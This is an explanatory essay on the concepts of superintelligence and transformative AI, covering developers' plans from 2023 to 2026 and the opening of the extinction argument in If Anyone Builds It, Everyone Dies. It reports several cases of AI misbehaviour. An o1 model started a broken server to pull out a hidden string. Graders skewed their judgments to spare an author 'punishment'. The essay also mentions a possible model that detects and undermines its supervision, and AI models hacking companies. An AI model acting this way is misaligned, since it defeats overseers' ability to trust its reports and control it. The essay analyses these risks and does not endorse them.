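# The return of superintelligence to the AI debate, 2023–2026

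## What superintelligence and transformative AI mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. People often use the two terms for the same imagined future, and one system could fit both, but the first term describes a system's abilities and the second describes its effects on society.

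From about 2016 to 2022, many researchers and funders who worried about AI risk preferred to talk about transformative AI. Since 2023, companies, campaigners and governments have gone back to talking about superintelligence, a much older idea.

### Definitions by ability

The idea of superintelligence, though not the word, goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person (quoted in full in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). His famous argument is that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines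 than people can, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. People who quote him often drop that condition. The argument relies only on the ability to design machines, though, so a machine that designed computers brilliantly and did little else well could set off the same loop.

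The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its present meaning. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. He left open whether it was conscious and what it was made of, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he did not count them as intellects, and they do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

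In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom shortened this to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. He dropped the word "best", but the definition is still usually read as a comparison with the best humans. On that reading, artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Both the margin and the breadth matter, so a chess program is not superintelligent even though it plays far better than any human.

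Bostrom also described three forms that such an intellect could take, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to his third chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems slow to it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, much as people manage work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, whose combined performance over a wide range of general tasks, according to the EA Forum entry on the term, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The forms suit different tasks, and *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel finish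 only a little earlier than one would. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower level of capability than superintelligence. It usually means AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, but some organisations, including OpenAI, define it differently.

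### Definitions by effect

The rival definition, of transformative AI, came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It was about to make AI risk a priority, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run it, wanted to say which AI he meant. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) first asks which developments in history were the most significant and whether anything in the field could compare, which he thought worth asking about any cause. It names the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition on that scale or larger.

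He knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version with three tests, any one of which is enough:

- Automated science: the AI can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- Automated jobs: the AI can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
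- Decisive AI technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or something else built around AI becomes the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky warned that neither the rough version nor the detailed one strictly implies the other. The jobs test is a test of ability, since a system that could do half the world's paid work at a competitive price would pass it as soon as its makers finished it, before anyone had lost a job. So ability and effect were somewhat mixed from the start.

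Readers also tended to underestimate the scale of change the definition described. In a later note, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". To show the scale it meant, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, which changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. Scholars also used the term inconsistently. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found that some writers meant a change like electricity, others meant one like the industrial revolution, and others meant what AI was already doing. A later version of the paper distinguished narrowly transformative AI, comparable to the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare; transformative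 AI, comparable to electricity; and radically transformative AI, comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the last category.

For her 2020 forecasting report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by how much it would speed up economic growth. Interviewed by Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she set the threshold at growth ten times faster than today's, which would mean the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Annual growth would rise from a little under 3% to about 32%. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she described an earlier tenfold increase, from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to 1% after it.

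An effect on the world economy is hard to forecast directly, so she forecast something else. Her proxy was a "transformative model", a single trained model that would produce the speed-up if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. The picture behind it was a virtual worker who could do what a human can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought this would be sufficient and perhaps slightly more than necessary. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, then estimated the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train such a model:

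training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience. She centred it on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. H is the horizon, roughly the number of seconds the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it is doing better or worse. The last term is the number of horizons needed to train a model with P parameters (its adjustable numbers), where K and α describe how the need for data grows with the model's size. For models built like the neural networks of the time, her median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on H, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. She then tried to estimate when somebody could afford that much computation. The best-known forecast of transformative AI was therefore in practice a forecast of when AI would have a certain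 ability, accompanied by an argument that this ability would have a transformative effect.

Karnofsky later made a similar shift. He focused on what he called PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of the report for lay readers on Cold Takes.

### OpenAI's definition of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition falls between those based on what a system can do and those based on its effect on the world. A system can qualify without being deployed, because the definition requires only the ability to outperform humans. But the definition covers only economically valuable work, so skills that nobody pays for don't count.

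OpenAI's definition is very close to the jobs test that Karnofsky had proposed two years earlier. His standard of performance is lower, since his AI only has to do the work, while OpenAI's has to do it better than people. He was stricter about cost, which OpenAI leaves out. He also fixed the list of jobs at 2016. OpenAI set no date, so the meaning of "most economically valuable work" can change if machines take over one kind of work and people shift to another. The company has since put less weight on the term "AGI", as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported in April, although it still appears in the mission statement at the top of OpenAI's *Our principles*.

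### Why researchers moved to effects after 2016

The concept of transformative AI was attractive partly because people could discuss it without assuming anything about how engineers would build it. Cotra told Filan that she and her colleagues wanted to avoid arguments over whether the AI would be a single unified program and whether it could feel or love. I think the gain was smaller than it sounds, because Bostrom had already left hardware and consciousness open in 1998. But Karnofsky did drop the requirement that the system be good at nearly everything.

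AI might be transformative even if it is narrower than a superintelligence. Karnofsky imagined AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, or AI that makes mass surveillance far cheaper by interpreting the data. He wanted to include such cases because their risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. His forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years also relied on there being many possible paths to it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone added the case of many separate AI services that together perform most paid work, with none of them general on its own. They also noted that past upheavals on this scale seem to have come from clusters of technologies rather than single inventions.

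"Transformative AI" also sounded less speculative than "superintelligence". Many experts thought that radical transformation by AI was centuries away or impossible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued that their milder category, for AI with effects on the scale of electricity's, gave a broader community of scholars a more acceptable way to discuss extreme effects. But the term was also vague, which later counted against it. When Filan suggested that the definition might not be concrete enough because it included so little about the machine, Cotra agreed that this was a drawback and said that she and her colleagues worked with more specific pictures in private.

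### Three imagined systems

The differences between the definitions are clearest in three hypothetical cases. In the first, one AI outperforms every human researcher in the natural sciences but is bad at everything else and is never used outside its laboratory. In the second, a company runs several million AIs, each of which is about as good as an average office worker and costs about as much. In the third, a single AI is better than every human at everything.

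| Imagined system | Superintelligence | AGI (charter definition) | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist-AI in a laboratory | No | No | Only if its discoveries get out |
| Millions of office-worker AIs | No | Probably not | Yes, with enough copies |
| AI better than everyone at everything | Yes, if the margin is large | Yes, if it is autonomous | Very probably, once people use it |

The scientist-AI is too narrow to meet the definitions based on ability, and research is too small a share of paid work for it to meet the charter's definition of AGI. Whether it is transformative depends on how its results are used outside the laboratory. If it designs a cheap fusion reactor that no one builds, the world outside stays the same. The same AI, with no change in its abilities, would pass the automated-science test if companies built the reactor and historians later credited it with a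 new industrial revolution.

No single office-worker AI outperforms anybody, so these AIs could only be superintelligent collectively. But several million average clerks resemble a very large company or a civil service, and Bostrom's collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform anything that already exists. Much better organisation or much higher speed could change the answer. The AIs probably don't meet the charter definition either, since they match people without outperforming them and much paid work is physical. Their economic effect depends on how many there are. The world has more than three billion workers, so a few million more would barely affect growth. But software is easy to copy, and Cotra said in the interview with Filan that an AI able to replace a remote worker at similar cost would be transformative. On that view, AI workers could transform the economy even if none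 of them were brilliant.

An AI that beats everyone at everything is mostly easy to classify, but to count as a superintelligence it must win by a wide margin. Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds", so a narrow win in every field would fall short. Karnofsky expected that any superintelligence would probably pass his automated-jobs test and so would probably transform the world. But a system that cost far more to run than people cost to employ would fail the jobs test, and one that its makers tested once and switched off would cause no transition.

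### The return of the word, 2023–2026

Transformative AI has not gone away as a term. Rosenfeld (2026), in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, writes as a deputy director at Coefficient Giving, which still has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. But superintelligence is now the more public word, and its return took about three years:

- May 2023: OpenAI's leaders publish proposals for governing superintelligence.
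- July 2023: OpenAI sets up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling superintelligent AI.
- June 2024: Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founds the company Safe Superintelligence.
- June 2025: Meta creates Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- October 2025: Campaigners publish a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
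- September 2026: The US administration adopts "Super Intelligence" as its name for all artificial intelligence.

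## The developers' case for building superintelligence

Six months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used "superintelligence" for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This is a lower standard than Bostrom's, since the AI only has to beat experts and doesn't have to do so by a wide margin. It also includes the amount of work the AI does, as well as its skill.

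OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence", published in May 2023, discussed existential risk, compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and proposed ways to govern it. It said leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year. It also proposed an international agency to oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The post suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make this practical. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits.

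They also gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the danger: it would lead to a much better world, and trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Most developers who have since declared the same aim repeat at least one of these reasons.

### The Superalignment team

Six weeks later OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling such systems. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two explained that they focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were unsure how fast the technology would develop and so aimed at the harder problem. They believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

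Leike and Sutskever admitted that nobody at OpenAI knew how to control a superintelligent system. The main method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It stops working once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, and the two expected this to happen with systems much smarter than their supervisors. Their plan was to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and have it work out how to align its more capable successors.

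The plan only works if the first automated researcher is trustworthy. OpenAI's team planned to use other AI systems to help people evaluate its work, to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and to train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over those four years.

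The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised share. One said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the share, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the end. Managers also repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

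Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They also wanted to rely more on testing models in development and less on theories about making much more powerful ones safe. There is a reasonable case for that, because researchers can experiment on models they have. But Leike's team existed because its founders expected the methods that worked on current models to fail on later ones.

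### OpenAI's aim moves past AGI

OpenAI remained just as interested in building superintelligence after losing the team. In September 2024 Altman wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*), which would put it between about 2030 and the mid-2030s. In December, in remarks quoted by Time, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", and that a long stretch of progress would separate it from superintelligence.

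A month later, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), he was "almost certain" that the company would build superintelligence by 2035. In May 2023, he had considered it conceivable by 2033.

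These remarks suggest one reason for the change of target. OpenAI had long promised that AGI would bring abundance and speed up science. If AGI can arrive while "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", as Altman said in December 2024, fulfilling those promises would require something more capable.

### New companies, and two in Asia

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them. The founders said their business model would insulate this work from short-term commercial pressure, according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. Leike had just complained about commercial pressure at OpenAI.

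Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, is named after its plan to build AI that improves itself, which the company has called the "fastest path to superintelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It then plans to apply the same approach to other sciences. Its founders came from Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Salesforce. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) put the company's value at $4.65 billion in May, when it had fewer than 30 employees and no product. In July it agreed to spend $410 million on computing from Amazon Web Services. In Amazon's announcement of the deal (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said that its automated research system could already "outperform years of human optimization".

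This is close to the loop that Good described in 1965. Clune, one of the founders, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the question for years and sees tremendous risks in the technology.

SoftBank and Alibaba have declared similar aims. Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that AI ten thousand times smarter than people could arrive within ten years, though it isn't clear what that would mean. He also said he thought he was born to make it happen. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. He promised more spending on AI infrastructure.

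### Personal and humanist superintelligence

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, a few weeks after the company created Meta Superintelligence Labs, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He envisaged everyone having their own to help them reach their goals, have adventures and be a better friend. It would probably run on devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. By contrast, he said, others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on handouts. *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (Karpf, 2025) called superintelligence "just a rebrand" of AGI.

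A year later, Zuckerberg (2026) made the argument at length in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July. He set out a philosophy based on individual empowerment, invention and a balance of power (summarised in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). On 10 August he expanded it to about 6,500 words in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. There he says only that superintelligence exceeds human capacity and does not define it further. He uses the word for his own agent, which watches him train and plans recipes for baking with his daughter, and later for a self-improving system that might command more intelligence than everyone else combined.

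Microsoft came to superintelligence late because its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited how much computation it could use to train a model (Fortune, 2025). Once new terms lifted those restrictions, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set up a superintelligence team in November 2025. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) begins with a conventional definition of superintelligence, but the "humanist" kind he wants to build is a set of systems that tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. One example is "medical superintelligence", which he describes as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, plus strong planning and prediction in hospitals and clinics. Such a system could be extremely valuable without meeting the definition he begins with.

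| Developer | When | What the word meant | What the developer promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May–July 2023 | AI dramatically more capable than AGI | 20% of its computing power to date for alignment, and a four-year goal |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | AI smarter than humans | A single product, with safety always ahead of capability |
| SoftBank | June 2024 | AI ten thousand times smarter than people | To help bring it about |
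| OpenAI | 2025 | AI that takes science well beyond what people can do alone | Alignment first, then cheap and wide access |
| Meta | July 2025–August 2026 | Mostly a personal agent, sometimes a self-improving system | Free or affordable access for everyone |
| Alibaba | September 2025 | AI that surpasses people and improves itself | More spending on infrastructure |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Specialised AI with limited autonomy | Human control ahead of maximum capability |
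| Recursive | May–July 2026 | AI that improves itself and automates discovery | The fastest route to it |

An argument about one kind of AI system may not apply to another. A specialised diagnostic tool may well be easy to control, but that is no evidence that people could control a system that outperforms them at everything. Such a system's ability to transform science is also no reason to expect the same from a personal assistant.

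Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly used terms other than "superintelligence". Anthropic describes its mission as helping the world safely make the transition through transformative AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI". Google DeepMind mostly uses "AGI". In 2023 its researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels and used "artificial superintelligence" only for the top one, where a system outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. Both companies compete with OpenAI to build the most capable general models, so readers can infer little about what they are building from the terms they use.

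### The benefits

The developers' case starts with science. Altman argues in *The Gentle Singularity* that scientific progress drives most other progress, and that a shortage of intelligence and energy has always held people back. AI that could do ten years of research in one would remove much of that limit. It could also speed up AI research itself, so the gains would compound. Suleyman points out that human intelligence, through science and technology, raised life expectancy from 30 to 75 over 250 years and made it possible to support eight times as many people. He thinks the gains of the next few decades will be much harder to get without AI. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy and storage before 2040, with AI playing a big part.

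Zuckerberg adds that people can ask only so many questions in a day, but that a superintelligence could invent an unlimited number of useful things for them. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases by the end of the century, and he now expects this to happen much sooner. If claims like these are even partly right, delaying superintelligence means that people will die of diseases that an earlier system would have cured.

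But many of these benefits may not need a superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says that "controllable AI tools" could deliver scientific breakthroughs and individual flourishing (quoted in Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Suleyman nearly agrees. He thinks his bounded systems could provide "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks. His best evidence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis, which solved 85% of the difficult case puzzles published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By his account, human doctors solve about 20% at most and order many more expensive tests. The result shows that a system can do well at difficult diagnosis puzzles without being better than people at everything, though it doesn't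 show how well the system would treat patients.

A supporter of Altman's view could reply that specialised tools only help with problems somebody has already identified, while a general intellect could notice problems and connections that nobody had thought to build a tool for. Altman expects superintelligent tools to take discovery "well beyond what we are capable of doing on our own". This seems a good reply for fundamental science, but it is much weaker for personal tutors, companions and medical diagnosis, which make up much of what Meta and Microsoft say they will offer.

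Developers also differ on how workers would fare. Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but thinks the world will be getting rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. Zuckerberg predicts more employment over time. He reasons that computing power will always be finite, so people will use it for the most valuable inventions before automating existing jobs. This is a reason to expect that people will still have work, but not that the work will pay well. If a machine can do a job cheaply, the cost of running it limits what an employer will pay a person to do the same job. Zuckerberg also expects a much harder transition if the companies focused on automating office work take the lead.

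### The claim that somebody will build it anyway

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders also argued that superintelligence would be hard to stop, because the potential gains were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year, more and more groups were trying, and the technology was already heading toward it. They said that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. If they are right, a developer that refuses to build superintelligence only leaves others to build it. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous might accept this argument.

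The falling cost of the necessary equipment is the most persuasive part of this argument. A ban that had to cover only a few giant data centres in its first year might have to cover far more sites ten years later, and inspections would become more intrusive.

Zuckerberg makes a version of the national rivalry argument. He believes rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, and that delaying American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

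One problem with the argument is that the developers help make it true. Sutskever signed the statement that the number of groups was "rapidly increasing", and about a year later he founded another group. Former leaders of existing AI labs founded Recursive. Each new company can point to the others as proof that nobody can stop the race. A company can answer that this is a collective action problem, in which each company might prefer that everybody slowed down but none gains much by slowing down alone.

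That argument supports an agreement, though, and OpenAI's own proposals included one. An agency that could inspect every large project and enforce a limit on annual growth in capability would need much of the monitoring required to enforce a ban. OpenAI's leaders could reply that a limit is easier to maintain, because developers who can still make progress legally have less reason to cheat. That may be true, but it would mean their objection to a ban is partly about incentives, not only surveillance.

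Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is a small piece of evidence that restraint is possible. It restricted one of the richest companies in the world, and Suleyman told Fortune that its cap on computation was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. But Microsoft got access to OpenAI's models in return, and the restrictions ended when the two companies renegotiated. Governments that distrust each other would find such an agreement much harder to write and enforce.

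Zuckerberg's point about copying also weakens his case. If rivals catch up by copying the leader, slowing the leader should slow them too, at least somewhat. He also defends distillation, in which developers train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives rivals another way to benefit from each American release. The argument about delay is stronger for rivals who can make the same advances independently. And a careful company that wins the race will have little time to take precautions if its lead lasts only a few months.

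### The claim that careful builders can steer it

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it may be better for careful people to build it first. This only helps if their care makes it safer, and the developers have quite different ideas about how it would.

Altman argues in *Reflections* that the best way to make AI safe is to release successive versions gradually, learn from what goes wrong and give society time to adapt. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he says developers should first solve alignment, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Gradual release lets real users find faults that laboratory tests miss, but it relies on the mistakes being small enough to recover from and on the developer noticing them. Leike and Sutskever warned in 2023 that a future model might detect its supervision during training and undermine it. In that case, a series of releases without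 trouble would be weak evidence that the next model is safe. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Altman's openness but accused him of reassuring readers when the default outcome is bad.

Safe Superintelligence tries to avoid the pressure that comes with selling products. Without products to release, it has no launch deadlines to meet, but it also learns less from users. It promises to advance as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which assumes that its founders can measure how far ahead safety is. The promise doesn't cover what they would do if safety fell behind while a competitor was close to succeeding.

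Zuckerberg doesn't believe anyone can make a single superintelligence benevolent. People want conflicting things, so any one system would have to favour some people over others. He would give everyone a superintelligent agent and rely on the agents to keep each other in check. He thinks that if only one side in a court case had a superintelligent lawyer, that side would win even when it was in the wrong, but if both sides had one, the result would be fairer than it is today. He makes the same argument about computer security, where AI could help defenders fix every system.

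This works best when the same tool helps the defender as much as the attacker. Pathogens may be an exception, because one person can release one, while a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. Zuckerberg suggests controlling dangerous physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. He also says that Meta should change its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear, but waiting for them is sensible only if the first one is small.

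He also argues that billions of people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions use and examine them, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. Social media feeds are a good counterexample. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes them as misaligned AI because they are very good at keeping people scrolling, but do it by working against what those people want in the long run. Billions of people use them anyway, many on platforms that Meta owns.

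Zuckerberg sees a harder problem in self-improvement. A system that worked on its own efficiency might, he says, get 100 times more intelligence out of the same power supply. His solution is for Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" to people's own goals. But a majority of the computers may not be a majority of the intelligence. Suppose a self-improving system runs on a share s of the world's computing power and uses it g times as efficiently as everyone else. Its share of the effective total is then:

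g × s / (g × s + 1 − s)

If g is 100, a system with 1% of the computers has just over half of the effective computing power. With 10% of them it has about 92%, even though people still direct the other 90%. Developers could restore the balance by quickly giving everyone's agents the same improvements, which would bring g down to 1. Zuckerberg expects innovations to spread within months. He also suggests that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and check each other, but he concedes that there may be no way to count on such systems being benevolent.

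Aguirre asked why Meta thought that it or anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" when AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Meta now requires its independent directors to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. This requirement puts a check on Zuckerberg's judgment, but it doesn't give the directors a technical method for controlling the model.

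Suleyman agrees with much of this criticism. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a "reassuring answer" on how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. Every lab and government would have to keep it contained and aligned permanently. He proposes building something more limited, and told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". A system restricted to one domain should be easier to control, so this proposal deals with the danger more directly than the other developers' proposals do. But it does so mainly by not building superintelligence in the usual sense, and it does not restrain anyone else. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe projects may develop faster and operate more freely, and says that overcoming this will take coordination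 among companies and governments.

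## The extinction argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The best-known case against building superintelligence is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which starts from a point close to Suleyman's admission that nobody can promise a safe one. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They say they are not exaggerating, but that the situation isn't hopeless, because nobody has built such a machine yet and people can still prevent it.

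Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that from 2000 to about 2022 it worked mainly on technical research into building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and that it has since turned to warning of the danger. The early warnings also publicised the idea of superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz's long and mostly favourable *Book Review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares's previous efforts helped to fund DeepMind and inspire OpenAI, and concludes that they "backfired spectacularly".

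*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "superintelligence" roughly as Bostrom did. It divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome, and says humans are still ahead of AI mainly in how general these skills are. *The Problem* (2025), a companion statement by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and other MIRI staff, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones".

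The book relies heavily on parables and historical comparisons. As premises and a conclusion, its argument runs:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and do not design what happens inside.
2. Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting.
3. A superintelligence with other aims would have a reason to displace people and the ability to do it.
4. Alignment would have to work on the first attempt that mattered, and nobody knows how to make it work.
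5. So no one should build a superintelligence.

### AI is grown and not designed

To train a language model, developers start with a huge array of random numbers, the model's weights. In a process called gradient descent, a program measures how far the model's output is from the target and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions the model can hold a conversation or write software, but nobody wrote the rules it uses to do this, and they can't simply be read off the weights.

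*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares understanding a model's insides to predicting a person's character from their DNA. A geneticist can tell from DNA that somebody has blue eyes, and in principle it contains a great deal more, but nobody knows how to extract it. Mowshowitz thinks researchers are making a little progress at understanding models, but that people often overstate it.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the inference that AI is dangerous because it is "grown". The reviewer argues that not completely understanding something is different from being unable to control it. People grew crops for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry, and markets and social norms also grew without a designer.

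That is right, and it shows that the first premise proves little alone. But the comparison is limited, because farmers learned from thousands of harvests, the survivors of a bad harvest could plant again, and wheat doesn't make plans. The second premise addresses whether an AI system would make plans of its own, and the fourth addresses whether people could try again after a failure.

### Training does not fix what the system wants

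The second premise combines the claim that a capable AI will want things at all with the claim that it will want the wrong things.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "want" to describe behaviour, not feelings. The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent does. The book argues that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to push past obstacles, because a system that gives up succeeds less often. Its example is a security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve a hidden string of text from a server. Because of a mistake, the server was not running, but o1 found a way to start it so that it returned the string directly.

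One such episode is weak evidence for a general law. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* mainly objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted the piece, he added a newer result from Anthropic that counted against this objection. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgment would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author. The models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time. When the threat was attached to positive judgments instead, the models, which had no memory of the first round, gave positive judgments only 3% of the time.

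This does look like wanting in the book's sense, since the models kept steering towards the same outcome when the route to it changed. It gives less support to the book's other claim, because sparing somebody punishment is a fairly kind thing to want. But the models' job was to grade accurately, and they let something else override it.

Mowshowitz raises a different doubt, that most people spend little of their time steering towards chosen outcomes and mostly act out of habit, which is sensible for a mind with limited resources. He expects a sufficiently advanced mind without such limits to steer all the time. If so, this premise becomes stronger as ability rises, and current models are unlikely to show its full effect.

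The claim that AI would want the wrong things rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them drives such as a taste for sugar and fat and an interest in sex, rather than a desire to maximise descendants. Those drives led to descendants in the conditions of the time, but conditions changed, and people now eat ice cream and use birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work similarly, giving a system whatever drives happen to produce good scores in training. Once the system has new options, acting on those drives may no longer produce good scores.

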